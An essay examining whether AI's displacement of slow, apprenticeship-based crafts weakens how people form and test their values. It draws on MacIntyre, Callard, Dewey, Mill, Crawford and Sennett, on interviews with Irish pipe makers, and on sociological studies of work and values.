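# Whether the loss of slow human practices weakens the sources of future values

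## What does it mean to call slow work a source of values?

Joiners, instrument makers, surgeons and experimental scientists take years to learn their work, and learn most of it beside people who already do it well. Some philosophers, anthropologists and writers on craft hold that these years change what learners care about as well as what they can do. They also hold that a society in which many people learn this way keeps handing down, inventing and correcting its ideas of what is worth wanting. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now supply many of the products of such work without the years of learning. The question is whether that weakens the process by which people arrive at their values, and whether anything would be worse if it did.

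### A pipe maker's education

*Experiences and Stories of Mastering a Craft* (McGing, 2025) describes a man in the west of Ireland, whom it calls Tom, who took up the uilleann pipes (Irish bagpipes blown with a bellows) in his youth. He wanted to play the tunes he heard on records by groups such as Planxty, and says he knew little about the history behind them. The record sleeves named older pipers, but he realized only later that these players had kept the instrument alive, and that when one of them, the pipe maker Leo Rowsome, died in 1970, Ireland may have had only one other pipe maker. Tom studied engineering, worked in product design and lost his job at forty. A master pipe maker with an order for eight practice sets then rang him for help. Tom objected that his degree had been all on computers, with only one afternoon at a lathe, but he went to help for five months.

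He can now make pipes. It is harder to list what he has come to care about, though the interviews record some of it. He takes satisfaction in a design that works, and he knows it works before anyone else has an opinion. He wants players to recognise a good set when they play one. He rings other makers when he needs to know something, and they tell him. He plays a set that Rowsome's father built in 1924.

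Matthew Crawford, a philosopher who writes about manual work, has an explanation for how such changes come about. In a passage from *The World beyond Your Head* (2015), reprinted by Mars Hill Audio, he describes a workshop of organ builders in Virginia. The learner hears a mentor's voice change, or sees pleasure on the mentor's face, at a detail that an outsider could not see. If all goes well, the learner starts to "care viscerally about quality". The builders can trace who taught whom across several shops, try to outdo rivals living and dead, and intend their organs to be in use in four hundred years. Someone with that last aim will spend an extra week on a joint that no customer will inspect.

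Some of Tom's care for his craft may have come before he started making pipes, so the workshop may deserve less credit for it. When he was out of work, a friend who had become a life coach asked him to describe his perfect life, and Tom wrote that he would love to make pipes and live by the sea. The same doubt applies to the furniture makers whom the anthropologist Marchand, in *Managing Pleasurable Pursuits*, studied on a two-year course in East London. Most of them hoped for autonomy over their work, and many tied carpentry to the pursuit of a satisfying life. An observer who meets them in the workshop cannot easily tell whether they developed those hopes there or arrived with them.

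### The terms

A practice, in the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's sense, is a shared, skilled activity with its own standards of excellence, such as joinery, medicine or chess. A slow practice is one that takes years to learn and whose defenders find much of its worth in the doing as well as in the product. Somerford's *Early lutherie experience* reports that violin makers who have finished a craft school often work for someone else for anything from a couple of years to a decade. The sociologist Richard Sennett gives one reason to think the length matters. He argues in Arquitectura Viva's *The Troubled Craftsman* that the ethical problems of craft appear only at mastery, because a beginner is too busy getting the thing to work.

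Practices yield two kinds of good. A person can have, and fully recognise, internal goods only by taking part, such as Tom's satisfaction in a design that works. External goods, such as money and status, can also come from elsewhere. Marchand's woodworkers strongly favoured internal goods. Trainees, teachers and administrators largely ignored training in business skills, although most of the trainees wanted to sell furniture for a living.

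Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and watching and cannot fully write down. Wooden boat builders call it getting the feel, and Martin (2018), in *Getting 'the feel'*, describes it as a change in how the learner perceives tools and materials. Glazer (2025), in *Senses of Value*, followed violin makers in Cremona, New York and Boston as they acquired specialised ways of seeing, hearing and touching, and argues that the uneven spread of these skills helps reproduce the violin sound of Western classical music. Tacit knowledge bears on values because someone who cannot hear the difference between two violins cannot prefer the better one for its sound, even if they sincerely say that sound matters.

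A value here means a view of what is worth wanting or doing, held firmly enough to guide a person's choices, even if it is unfinished. *Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological critique of the assumptions behind AI, describes values as open and still forming. It repeats the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's warning that a number may capture what a value is today but stop it from developing, because people start working on the number and stop asking what they care about. If values were fixed by adulthood, a trade that people enter at sixteen or forty could do little to change them.

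A source of values is any process through which people form, test or revise their values. This is different from something people value. Many buyers treasure hand-cut joinery that hasn't changed them, and an apprenticeship might change someone who hated it. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) separates three reasons for caring how a text was produced. First, the process may be evidence of something hidden, as an essay is evidence of what a student knows. Second, it may form the person who goes through it, as writing the essay develops the student's thinking. Third, it may be part of what the thing is. The paper's example of the third reason is Bob Dylan's autograph. In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for hand-signed books learned that a machine had signed them, and they felt cheated although the signatures looked right. Their complaint did not depend on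 whether signing the books would have improved Dylan's values. Only the second reason makes a process a source of values, and many complaints about machine-made work rest on the other two.

### Passing on, finding and testing

A source of values can do three different jobs, and McGing's interviews happen to contain an example of each.

Slow work can pass on values that already exist. A knitter called Anne remembers the thrill of her aunt trusting her with an unfinished piece. She learned techniques and patterns from the women around her. She also learned that they took pride in what they made and that a mistake only meant going back and starting again.

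New values can develop within a slow practice. Pipe makers tell stories of early nineteenth-century makers who took a customer's instrument at the workshop door, sent the customer away and locked themselves in so that nobody could learn how they made reeds. Makers today share what they know, and openness has replaced secrecy as part of being a good pipe maker. Tom credits the pipers' association, Na Píobairí Uilleann, with much of this change, and it surely helps that demand for pipes exceeds supply. The new value at least took hold within the practice.

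Slow work can also test values and show that one is mistaken. Carina Coyne, who farms about 120 sheep on the border of Mayo and Galway, let the fleeces go to waste because they fetched so little. Then she knitted a blanket from shop-bought wool, and it gave no heat. A second blanket, from wool that cost her a few hundred euros, was far better. She had judged her fleeces by their market price, but she learned from the blankets that good wool was worth more than that, and she began to keep and spin her own.

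Researchers who study culture as an evolving system describe three similar processes: transmission, variation and selection. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites a 2023 argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that intelligent machines are changing all three at once. Transmission and variation closely match the jobs of passing on and finding values, but selection is a poor match for testing them. Cultural selection is the process by which some ideas spread and others die out, and an idea can spread because it is catchy or because powerful people enforce it. Testing a value means finding out whether it deserves to be held, so a society may have plenty of selection but very little testing.

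A source may also serve one function well and another badly. For example, a closed guild could pass down its standards for centuries without ever asking whether they were right.

### The thesis as a chain

The worry about slow practices and future values is best set out as four claims:

1. Slow practices form the values of the people who take part in them.
2. AI and other machines displace those practices.
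3. No other source of values does the same job.
4. The values that result are worse, by some standard that a person can defend.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gave each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all four together about a 24 per cent chance.

The claim that slow work forms people's values fails if crafts mainly attract people who already care about quality. For society as a whole, it also fails if people don't apply what they learn to care about outside the workshop. A luthier, for example, may take great care over varnish but little over how he treats other people. Marchand (2008) draws on years of work with minaret builders in Yemen, mud masons in Mali and woodworkers in London to argue that apprenticeship grounds "personal formation" as well as technical skill. Fieldwork like this can document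 how people change in detail, but it has no matched group of people who did not do an apprenticeship.

Displacement looks more likely than it did a few years ago. Rousse and Scapini point out that generative AI lets novices produce outputs that once required a long apprenticeship. But people won't necessarily stop serving apprenticeships. After the Second World War, factory guitars seemed about to replace handmade ones. Aldrich (2018), in *Highly-Skilled Craft Workers Who Make Guitars...*, draws on Kathryn Dudley's ethnography to describe how a small group of makers survived by sharing information and founding fairs, magazines and associations.

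Families, religions, friendships, sports and political movements all shape what people want, so the claim that nothing else could do what slow work does needs strong evidence. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, disputes the treatment of human values as an arbitrary set of facts with no known origin. If he is right and values grow out of stable features of human life, they might easily survive the end of joinery. The claim that slow work is irreplaceable is more plausible for some of the particular things it does. Parents and schools can pass on respect for good work, but it is less obvious what would replace the cold blanket.

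Calling a change in values a loss also requires a standard for judging it. Values often change with technology, and people rarely mourn the esteem that saddle makers enjoyed before the car. If we call a change a loss because future people will care less about craftsmanship, we judge them by the very value in dispute. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour rightly require anyone who alleges a loss to explain why the old activity is still essential once an automated alternative exists. Nostalgia is also a hazard. The historical study *Apprenticeship, Flexibility, and Rigidity* argues that the opposition between craft and technological innovation is probably an invention of the nineteenth century.

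One standard that doesn't assume any craft value is correct is whether people can still notice and correct their own mistakes about what matters. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use mathematical models to study a related danger. If developers fit AI systems to human values but do not let the systems adapt as those values change, today's values may become locked in. Anyone unsure which present values are wrong has reason to fear that outcome, whether or not they value craft.

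### Neighbouring worries

The thesis is easily confused with more familiar complaints, the most common of which is about jobs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments about AI risk into their steps, sets out the argument that AI displaces workers and that, because work gives many people identity and purpose, the displaced face a crisis that income or leisure cannot fully fix. That argument is about the welfare of people who lose their work, whereas the thesis about values could be true even if everyone had a job. For example, hospitals now use AI to write up clinical notes. A trainee doctor who no longer writes them keeps the salary and title but loses an exercise that forced them to pull the evidence together and commit to an assessment.

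Losing a skill is also different from losing a source of values. People may lose a skill they had, which is called deskilling, or never acquire it because a machine did the work from the start of their training, which is called never-skilling. Economists worry about both because apprenticeship passes tacit knowledge from one generation to the next. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how technology can change which novices learn from which experts, and so what expertise survives, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Even if robots preserved every joint and cut perfectly, which would end the worry about skill, the worry about values would remain.

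Enjoyment matters to many makers, and Marchand (2022) includes it in the title of *The Pursuit of Pleasurable Work*. But if enjoyment were the whole concern, any equally absorbing pastime would make up for the loss of slow work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the risk that people will stop valuing human effort. That risk concerns people's opinion of work, whereas the thesis is that slow work shapes how people think.

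### Slow or human?

The phrase "slow human practice" joins two properties that do not always occur together. Dough rises slowly even when nobody is in the room, and surgery is a human practice in which a surgeon may have to act within seconds. Writers who defend craft against machines disagree about whether its value comes from being slow or from being done by people.

Some accounts treat slow work as a source of values because it gives people time. *Identity in craft* (Knutas, 2013) studies a rural Norwegian bakery known for its slow pace and argues that this pace gives bakers time to understand their craft and its tradition. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) makes a similar case about teaching. It argues that a teacher who asks AI to study the handwriting and stylistic quirks of thirteen-year-olds ends up with more time but knows the children less well. On this account, machines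 do harm by hurrying people, so a machine that left people enough time would do little harm.

Other accounts emphasize the human part of slow human practices. In Crawford's account, a learner needs a mentor's face. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Its account of culture rests on the fact that ideas and values have so far needed human hosts to survive. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a split between the outward form of intellectual products and the thought and values that used to produce them. None of these accounts depends on speed, so by their standards a mathematician who understood in an afternoon what had taken colleagues ten years would have missed nothing.

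The values may come from the risk in the work rather than its slowness. In 1968 the furniture maker David Pye described a "workmanship of risk", in which the quality of the result is at stake throughout the making, and Huang thinks this risk keeps a maker alert and engaged. Tom remembers his five months at the lathe as a "big fast learning curve", which fits Pye's idea better than it fits praise of slowness, although he had already been playing the pipes for more than twenty years.

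The answers lead to different remedies for the trainee doctor whose notes an AI system now writes. If the values come from spending time on the work, the hospital should give the trainee longer with each patient, and it can keep the software. If they come from human company, a senior doctor should go through the trainee's reasoning with them. If they come from taking risks, the trainee should have to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the system's.

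## How could doing something slowly change what a person values?

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to play chess but badly wants candy. An adult promises the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing one game a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is hard but possible. While candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. With luck, the child later starts to care about the analysis and rivalry that chess calls for, and would then lose something he or she wants by cheating.

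The story comes from MacIntyre's *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from chapter 14 of *After Virtue*. The change of values it describes is very small, and MacIntyre doesn't explain how it happens. He writes only that "we may hope" for it. Other philosophers, and several writers on craft, have tried to explain how such a change happens.

### What a practice does to its members

Each clause of MacIntyre's definition of a practice bears on how values change. The definition begins with a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity". Tic-tac-toe is too simple to qualify. Throwing a football well and planting turnips don't qualify either, because they are only parts of football and farming. MacIntyre also excludes bricklaying but includes architecture. On this view long training isn't enough, since someone could spend years perfecting one joint without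 learning why furniture makers prefer it to another. A maker working alone still counts as cooperating, because they work to standards that earlier makers set.

People who take part in a practice obtain "goods internal to that form of activity". They can describe these goods only by pointing to that practice or one very like it, and outsiders easily miss them. Kazakov (2021), in *Exclusion and Legitimacy*, gives an example from guitar making. A dozen Stratocaster-style guitars priced from a hundred dollars to ten thousand would look more or less the same, and only someone with experience of guitars could tell how good each one was. External goods such as money and fame always belong to somebody, and usually leave less for everyone else. Internal goods can benefit everyone in the practice, as they did when Turner changed the painting of seascapes and W. G. Grace changed batting in cricket.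 A person who comes to want internal goods has therefore acquired wants that a rival's success can satisfy.

People reach these goods by trying to meet standards of excellence that partly define the activity. Beginners have to accept the standards before they are fit to judge them. MacIntyre's example is a listener who won't admit to being a poor judge of music and so never learns to hear Bartók's last quartets. Learners let other people overrule their tastes for a while, and their tastes shift, which is the closest the definition comes to a mechanism. Kazakov's version of the candy story shows how a wage can help. A guitar-shop assistant gets four dollars an hour more for helping the shop's luthier, plus half the profit on any instrument set-up that the luthier doesn't need to correct. Even an assistant who wants only the money has to learn to notice what the luthier notices to earn that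 share of the profit.

Cheating breaks the link between reward and attention. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, applies this argument to students who use generative AI uncritically and so get the grade without training their judgement.

In the last part of MacIntyre's definition, "human conceptions of the ends and goods involved" in a practice grow systematically. Practitioners come to want something new, whereas the child at the chessboard learns to want what chess players already wanted. MacIntyre's example is portraiture. Medieval painters of saints made icons, and nobody asked whether the painted St Peter looked like Peter. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters tried to capture a particular woman's heavy eyelids and the lines around her mouth. Rembrandt combined the two aims in naturalistic portraits that were also icons. A patron in 1300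 could not have ordered such a portrait, because painters took more than three centuries to arrive at that aim.

If MacIntyre is right, people can discover values through a practice as well as pass them on. But these values develop over generations of painters, and any one painter may work for a lifetime without adding to them. This development may not happen in every trade. In *Moral Education at Work*, Sinnicks (2017) points out that farming serves an end outside itself, food, and doesn't progress through history as physics does, although he still thinks such work can count as a practice. If he is right about farming, many crafts may be better at passing values on than at producing them. The Irish pipe makers who gave up secrecy for openness are a partial counterexample, since their idea of a good maker changed while the pipes stayed much the same.

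### Wanting something before understanding it

In MacIntyre's example, an adult plans how the child will come to value something. Adults often try to acquire a value on their own, which looks paradoxical, because someone who doesn't already see the worth of classical music seems to have no reason to try to love it, and someone who does see it doesn't need to learn.

Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, calls this kind of effort aspiration, and her book *Aspiration* (2018) is about how it can be rational. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't love music yet but does more than her grade requires. Callard argues that the student has a "proleptic" (anticipatory) reason. She uses whatever motive she has, perhaps admiration for a teacher or a promise of chocolate at the end of the symphony, as a stand-in for a better motive that she can't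 yet feel. As she listens, she begins to hear more, the music itself gives her some reason to go on, and she relies less on the chocolate.

This fills the gap in MacIntyre's account, and it also bears on the suspicion that crafts merely attract people who already share their values. The piper Tom started because he liked the tunes on some records. On Callard's view, a learner needs an early attraction like that to begin, but it falls well short of the value Tom ended up with. We would expect keen beginners whether the workshop changes people's values or only attracts people who already hold them, so a beginner's enthusiasm is not evidence for either explanation.

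Callard's theory also explains how a person can come to hold a value more easily than it explains whether they should. A recruit to a brutal regiment could start by admiring a sergeant and, through small steps that each seem sensible, come to sincerely despise civilians.

### Testing a value by living with it

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people could check their values in much the way they check other beliefs. His *Theory of Valuation* (1939) distinguishes prizing something, which is holding it dear, from appraising it, which is judging it by what it takes to get and what follows from having it. A person runs into some trouble or lack and forms an idea of what would put it right, which Dewey calls an end-in-view. The value is a hypothesis until the person acts on that idea, finds out whether the result removes the trouble and what that took, and keeps or revises the want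 accordingly.

Dewey uses Charles Lamb's comic tale of the discovery of roast pork to illustrate the need to weigh an end against the means of reaching it. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and people go on burning down houses to get more. The story is funny because they value the pork without considering whether it is worth a house.

Carina Coyne's blanket was cold, which led her to think again about the fleeces she had been throwing away. This is a small example of Dewey's method, but it also shows a difficulty in using Dewey to defend craft, because a machine-knitted blanket of the same poor wool would have been just as cold. Much of Dewey's test consists of using a thing, which buyers can do as well as makers. Making the blanket also teaches the maker how much work and material it takes, while a buyer sees only the price.

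John Stuart Mill argued eighty years before Dewey that whole ways of life need testing in practice. In the passage of *On Liberty* that Lee (2003) reprints in *Experiments in Living*, Mill calls for "different experiments of living", so that people can prove the worth of ways of life by trying them. *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) proposes that Mill's own life was one of these experiments.

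James Mill raised his son, John Stuart Mill, on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham. Bentham held that pleasures do not differ in quality and that it is arbitrary which objects give rise to them, as *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains. The younger Mill read Bentham in the winter of 1821, aged fifteen, and found "an object in life; to be a reformer of the world", as he put it in the *Autobiography*, which Landow reproduces. The introduction to *Mill on Ethics & Religion* dates his mental collapse to the autumn of 1826. He asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and found that he would not. He kept working "mechanically, by the mere force of habit", according to an early draft quoted in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover, and he came to believe that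 a good life requires the cultivation of feeling.

Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes the standard that Anderson draws from Mill's life. A conception of the good has to offer a self-understanding that the person finds compelling and explain the person's crisis and recovery. Mill's life counts as evidence against Bentham's theory because the theory gave him no remedy for his misery.

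Mill's experiment is hard to interpret. Landow reports a critic's observation that Mill's recovery began with tears over a memoir in which a father dies, and that Mill never made the obvious connection with his own domineering father. If the critic is right, Mill may have been wrong about what had made him ill. In *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, Clark (2010) reads the *Autobiography* as a record of failures of development, and gives aesthetic and emotional capacities a distinctive place in the best life. A reader could conclude that Mill's education had failed him and that Bentham's theory was only partly to blame. A single life rarely isolates one cause, but a person can still learn from their own that a value they sincerely hold doesn't work for them. Mill could hardly have learned this by argument, since he had known the arguments since boyhood.

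Schliesser compares Anderson's reading with a more collective one by the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, in which groups discover over long periods how to live together. The mill owner Robert Owen presented his factory village at New Lanark as an experiment of roughly this kind. He reported more than twenty years of trials and drilled the villagers in his principles from an early age. He claimed that the results held for "all times, persons, and circumstances", but he did not publish the data.

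An apprentice may be in Mill's position or in that of Owen's villagers. Mill thought that people who take their rule of conduct from other people's customs lack "the chief ingredient of individual and social progress". MacIntyre insists that nobody can enter a practice without accepting its authority. The two views are compatible if apprentices obey first and criticize later, and MacIntyre says that standards are open to criticism. But apprentices cannot reach that later stage if masters never listen to the people they have trained.

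### What the material adds

For MacIntyre, other people do most of the correcting. Writers on craft give a large share of it to wood and metal.

Matthew Crawford worked as an electrician's helper and later left a Washington think tank to repair motorcycles. In *Shop Class as Soulcraft*, Crawford (2006) argues that a craftsman has to reckon with "the infallible judgment of reality". An electrician can't explain away lights that don't come on, or a mechanic an engine that won't start, the way people who talk for a living can reinterpret their failures. Mechanics therefore get into the habit of deferring to something other than their own opinions. Crawford thinks this habit amounts to a value, namely respect for the difference between a right way and a wrong way, regardless of who is asking.

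He takes his best illustration from George Sturt, a schoolteacher who took over his family's wheelwright's shop in 1884. One job there was shaping felloes, the curved sections of a wooden wheel's rim. Finished felloes might look alike, but every block of timber was different, and its knots, splits and bark-covered edges gave the workman a fresh problem "every few minutes". A man who ignored the grain spoiled the piece, but the wood would "lend its own special virtues" to one who understood it.

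Reality is infallible about fewer things than Crawford's phrase suggests. If a motorcycle starts, the mechanic knows the diagnosis was right, but not whether the repair was a good use of a week. Crawford's own examples show electricians learning another standard, neatness, from each other. He admired an electrician's conduit, bent into nested curves that all ended in the same plane, although the current would have flowed through uglier bends. He also took pride in neat wiring that he then closed up inside walls, thinking that another electrician might see it someday.

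In what David Pye calls the workmanship of risk, the result depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care, according to the definition reprinted in Rowden's *The Art of Workmanship*. In its opposite, the workmanship of certainty, the quality is settled before anyone makes a single thing to sell. Mortise & Tenon Magazine's *The Risk is to the Object Itself* gives Pye's chief example of certainty, the printing press, and stresses that by risk he means danger to the work, not to the worker. If this danger keeps makers attentive, as Huang thinks, then after enough years they might stay attentive and care about doing the job well even when nothing could go wrong.

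This last step goes beyond Pye's definition, which classifies kinds of work. Pye did not oppose machines. One chapter of his *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* is titled "Is anything done by hand?", and Mortise & Tenon Magazine's *There is Much More in Workmanship than Not Spoiling the Job* quotes his view that risk in a pure form has "hardly ever been known", because even ancient craftsmen used jigs and templates. In *The Nature and Aesthetics of Design*, a reviewer for the programmers' association ACCU infers that an object made by hand with enough jigs counts as manufactured, and asks which of the two kinds of work sounds more like software. If risk forms a maker's values, we would expect some programmers to acquire those values and some hand workers not to.

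Richard Sennett's *The Craftsman* (2008) considers resistance and attention together with the time they take. He defines craftsmanship by the desire to do a job well for its own sake, and he thinks people strengthen that desire by returning to the same work repeatedly. He cites an architect's remark that drawing a site's contours and trees by hand fixes the site in the mind in a way that letting a computer redraw it does not. Crawford, following Sennett, adds that people in management use the word "ingrown" for workers who stay with one task until they get it right.

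### Does the work have to be slow?

Resistance doesn't require slowness. Sturt's timber presented a new problem every few minutes, and a goalkeeper or a programmer hunting for a bug meets something they can't wish away at least as often. Learning to work timber takes years because no single block contains every kind of knot. A simulator that presented the rare cases within a month might shorten this part of an apprenticeship without much loss to the apprentice's values.

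Correction by other people can also be quick. Crawford says any mechanic will tell you that it helps to have others around to test your reasoning. When he was stuck on an obscure European motorcycle, he could telephone Fred Cousins in Chicago. He had to earn that advice through a nationwide network of favours, and he did his part by regularly sending European beer. People take years to build that sort of trust, but they can build it while working fast.

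Delay is harder to replace, because some results, such as whether a joint lasts or an ambition keeps seeming worthwhile, only appear with time. A wheelwright who chose the wrong tree, or felled it in the wrong season, might not find out until long after the wheel had left the shop. Mill held his first set of values for almost five years before they stopped motivating him. Delay usually hinders the teaching of a skill, though, because learners who hear about a mistake at once know which movement caused it. A good apprenticeship therefore corrects a learner's technique right away but allows much longer for correcting their aims.

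The case that pace itself matters is strongest where the same people do the same thing at two speeds. Kazakov describes academic philosophers who read under pressure to publish. They weigh each text against the others they could be reading, skim the less promising ones and search the rest for material they can use. He quotes an interview with Rebecca Comay, a philosopher in Toronto who learned as a child never to write in a book and still can't make notes in a hardback. Without a pencil, she says, "You are forced to read." A reader who has already decided what to get out of a book is unlikely to come away wanting something different, so hurry could well block the change that MacIntyre and Callard describe. But these philosophers are short of time because their careers depend on output, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the speed and how much from the career. A retired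 professor might read just as fast and still be open to persuasion.

Slowness by itself probably does little to change what a person values, with two exceptions. It matters a great deal when a value concerns things that take years to turn out well or badly, and it gives people room to follow an interest that nobody is paying for. Otherwise, the effect of a long apprenticeship seems to depend mostly on how many problems learners face and the quality of the people they work with. A shorter, more intense training could supply both, at least for some learners.

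### Hospitals, guilds and other homes of practices

The hurried philosophers illustrate the conflict MacIntyre describes between practices and institutions. Chess, physics and medicine are practices, while chess clubs, laboratories and hospitals are institutions. No practice lasts long without an institution, but institutions have to deal in money, power and status, so they can always corrupt the practices they sustain. MacIntyre thinks only people with enough justice, courage and truthfulness can prevent this.

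*Virtuous Organizations in the Age of AI* (Giarmoleo, García Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to nursing. Nursing's internal goods include a helping relationship with the patient and the skill and wisdom to sustain it. Hospitals under pressure to cut costs are adopting care robots, which can lift patients and manage medicines. The robots may free nurses to talk with patients, or they may draw nurses' attention from the patient to the machine. Whether they strengthen or weaken the practice depends largely on what the hospital does with the hours it saves, and could vary from ward to ward.

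Replying to critics, MacIntyre (2013) concedes that the dominant institutions of modern life are hostile to the virtues, but maintains that practices "cannot but remain central to human life", so people keep rediscovering why the virtues matter. If he is right, practices can remain a source of values even if particular crafts are lost. But he was writing before machines could do so much of the work within practices, and his confidence depends on people continuing to take part.

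The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *The European Guilds* (2019), documents how guilds commonly barred women from apprenticeship and mastership, with limited exceptions for masters' widows, and kept out Jews, migrants and people of illegitimate birth. A defender of craft might be tempted to use the distinction between practice and institution to blame the guilds for these exclusions rather than the crafts themselves.

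Elizabeth Frazer and Nicola Lacey object to MacIntyre's account of practices in *MacIntyre, Feminism and the Concept of Practice* (1994), and Kazakov sets out their case in detail. They argue that because MacIntyre defines virtues as the qualities people need to obtain the goods of practices, he seems committed to calling wholehearted service to an evil practice virtuous. Their deeper complaint is that he has no theory of power. He describes practitioners as equals who argue about standards, but in law, politics and the universities, men set the standards while women were absent. Women who entered later found ideas of good work that had women's exclusion "at their very heart", and they had less power than their colleagues to change those ideas.

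MacIntyre anticipated the first complaint. In *After Virtue* he allows that there might be evil practices, though he doubts that torture, for example, fits the definition. He adds that people can use a virtue to criticise a practice. Kazakov finds this adequate, because practices are only the first of three stages in MacIntyre's theory. The later stages concern how the goods of different practices fit into a whole life and a longer moral tradition, and justice gets its full meaning only there. On this account, a craft cannot fully correct its own values, because the standard for condemning a cruel or closed trade comes partly from outside the trade.

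MacIntyre's brief reply on power was that excluding women harms practices as well as women. Kazakov calls this answer "somewhat tone-deaf" and tries to give a better one on his behalf. He suggests that male power distorted the standards by which philosophers recognised philosophy's internal goods, but was never one of those goods itself. On this view, critics can attack the standards without giving up the activity. The psychologist Carol Gilligan did this when she challenged the accepted measures of good moral reasoning without rejecting moral reasoning itself.

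The reply is persuasive about what reform could achieve, but it doesn't explain how outsiders would get insiders to listen. MacIntyre holds that only people with experience of a practice can judge its goods, but that experience may even hide the problem from them. Kazakov cites research, via the philosopher Cressida Heyes, in which people rated the same CV more highly under a man's name than under a woman's, then denied that sex should make any difference. The finding suggests that competent judges can apply a standard unfairly without noticing, and a trade that admits only one sort of person has nobody inside to point this out.

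### Outside the workshop

Even if a fair and open trade teaches its members to care about truth and good work, they may not apply those values outside it. MacIntyre accepts that great violinists can be vicious and great chess players mean-spirited, but he says such people depend on the virtues of others and miss the internal goods themselves. The first claim is plausible, because an orchestra of liars would soon stop improving. The second is harder to believe, because a violinist who is cruel to her family may still hear everything in the music.

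Early in *The Craftsman*, Sennett discusses a more serious case, that of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. The physicists had standards of excellence, demanding colleagues and an intense desire to get the work right. Those values helped them build the bomb but gave them little guidance on whether to build it. Sennett's remedy, which owes a good deal to Dewey, is for makers to raise ethical questions during the work rather than after it. This is advice about how to run a workshop, and it implies that the work alone won't raise those questions.

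Crawford is more hopeful. He acknowledges that political thinkers from Aristotle to Jefferson considered the mechanic too narrow to care about the public good, but answers that they wrote before mass communication, when conformity was a smaller danger. He thinks that people whose daily work must meet standards no salesman can talk away are "perhaps" better able to resist commercial and political demagogues. His caution is warranted, since he offers no evidence beyond his own experience, and a mechanic's good judgment about machines might not extend to politics. If Crawford is right, people who do exacting and independent work should differ from others in their opinions on matters unrelated to their jobs, and sociologists have measured whether they do.

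## Does the work people do measurably change their values?

In 1964 interviewers asked 3,101 employed men across the United States about their work and their views on obedience, morality and luck. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler wanted to know whether the men's work helped to explain their views. Interviewers spoke to 687 of the men again in 1974, along with many of their wives, and carried out a third round of interviews in 1994–95. *Occupational Self-Direction, Intellectual Functioning, and Self-Directed Orientation in Older Workers* (Schooler, Mulatu and Oates, 2004) analyses the 244 men and women who had jobs both in 1974 and twenty years later.

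The study rates each job for "occupational self-direction". A job scores high if it takes thought and independent judgement, the boss supervises loosely, and the tasks are hard to predict. The study also combines people's views on authority, morality and fate into a "self-directed orientation". Respondents said, for example, whether they agreed that obedience to parents is the most important thing to teach children, or that anything is all right so long as you stay out of trouble. None of these questions mentions a job, so they are a fair test of Crawford's hope that exacting, independent work makes people more independent elsewhere.

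People in self-directed jobs held more self-directed views. Schooler and colleagues conclude that such work makes people more independent-minded, and that independent-minded people are more likely to get and keep it. The work affected people aged 58 to 83 about as much as people in their forties and fifties, which is evidence against the view that values become fixed early in life.

An earlier analysis, *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility* (Kohn and Schooler, 1978), followed the men over the first ten years. It estimated that complex work affected a man's intellectual flexibility about a quarter as much as his own earlier flexibility did. Flexibility had an even larger effect on the complexity of his work, though it took longer to appear. In the main 2004 model, the effect of flexibility on work was too small to distinguish from zero.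 The two analyses used different measures and people of different ages, but a disagreement this large suggests that the method is better at finding a link between work and flexibility than at estimating how much each affects the other.

Researchers didn't randomly assign these people to their jobs, so the conclusion about cause depends on a statistical model and its assumptions. One important assumption is that there is no direct path from a person's job in 1974 to their views in the 1990s. Schooler and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate therefore combines the present job's influence with any lingering influence of the old one. It can't show how long a job's influence lasts after someone leaves.

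The study also fits craft less well than it first appears to. Interviewers collected information on how complex each person's work with things was, but the 2004 analysis kept only the ratings for data, people and the job overall. A joiner's skill with timber therefore counts only through the overall rating. An apprentice whose master says what to do and how to do it would score low on self-direction. If Kohn and Schooler are right, years of close supervision should make apprentices more conformist, at least until they start working on their own.

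### Fishing alone and fishing in crews

A stronger test would compare people who had little say in how they worked. In the Brazilian state of Bahia, fishermen on a large lake use light gear and boats too small for a second person. About 50 kilometres away, on the coast, the waves and heavier fish require nets that one person can't haul, so fishermen go out in crews of two to eight. Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013) report in *Rise and fall of competitiveness in individualistic and collectivistic societies* that they met no fisherman who had moved between the two settings. Incomes and schooling were much the same in both.

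Each fisherman threw a tennis ball ten times at a bucket three metres away. Beforehand, he chose to be paid either one unit of money per hit, or three units per hit if he beat an unknown opponent and nothing if he lost. Of the 191 lake fishermen, 45.6 per cent chose to compete, compared with 27.6 per cent of the 98 sea fishermen.

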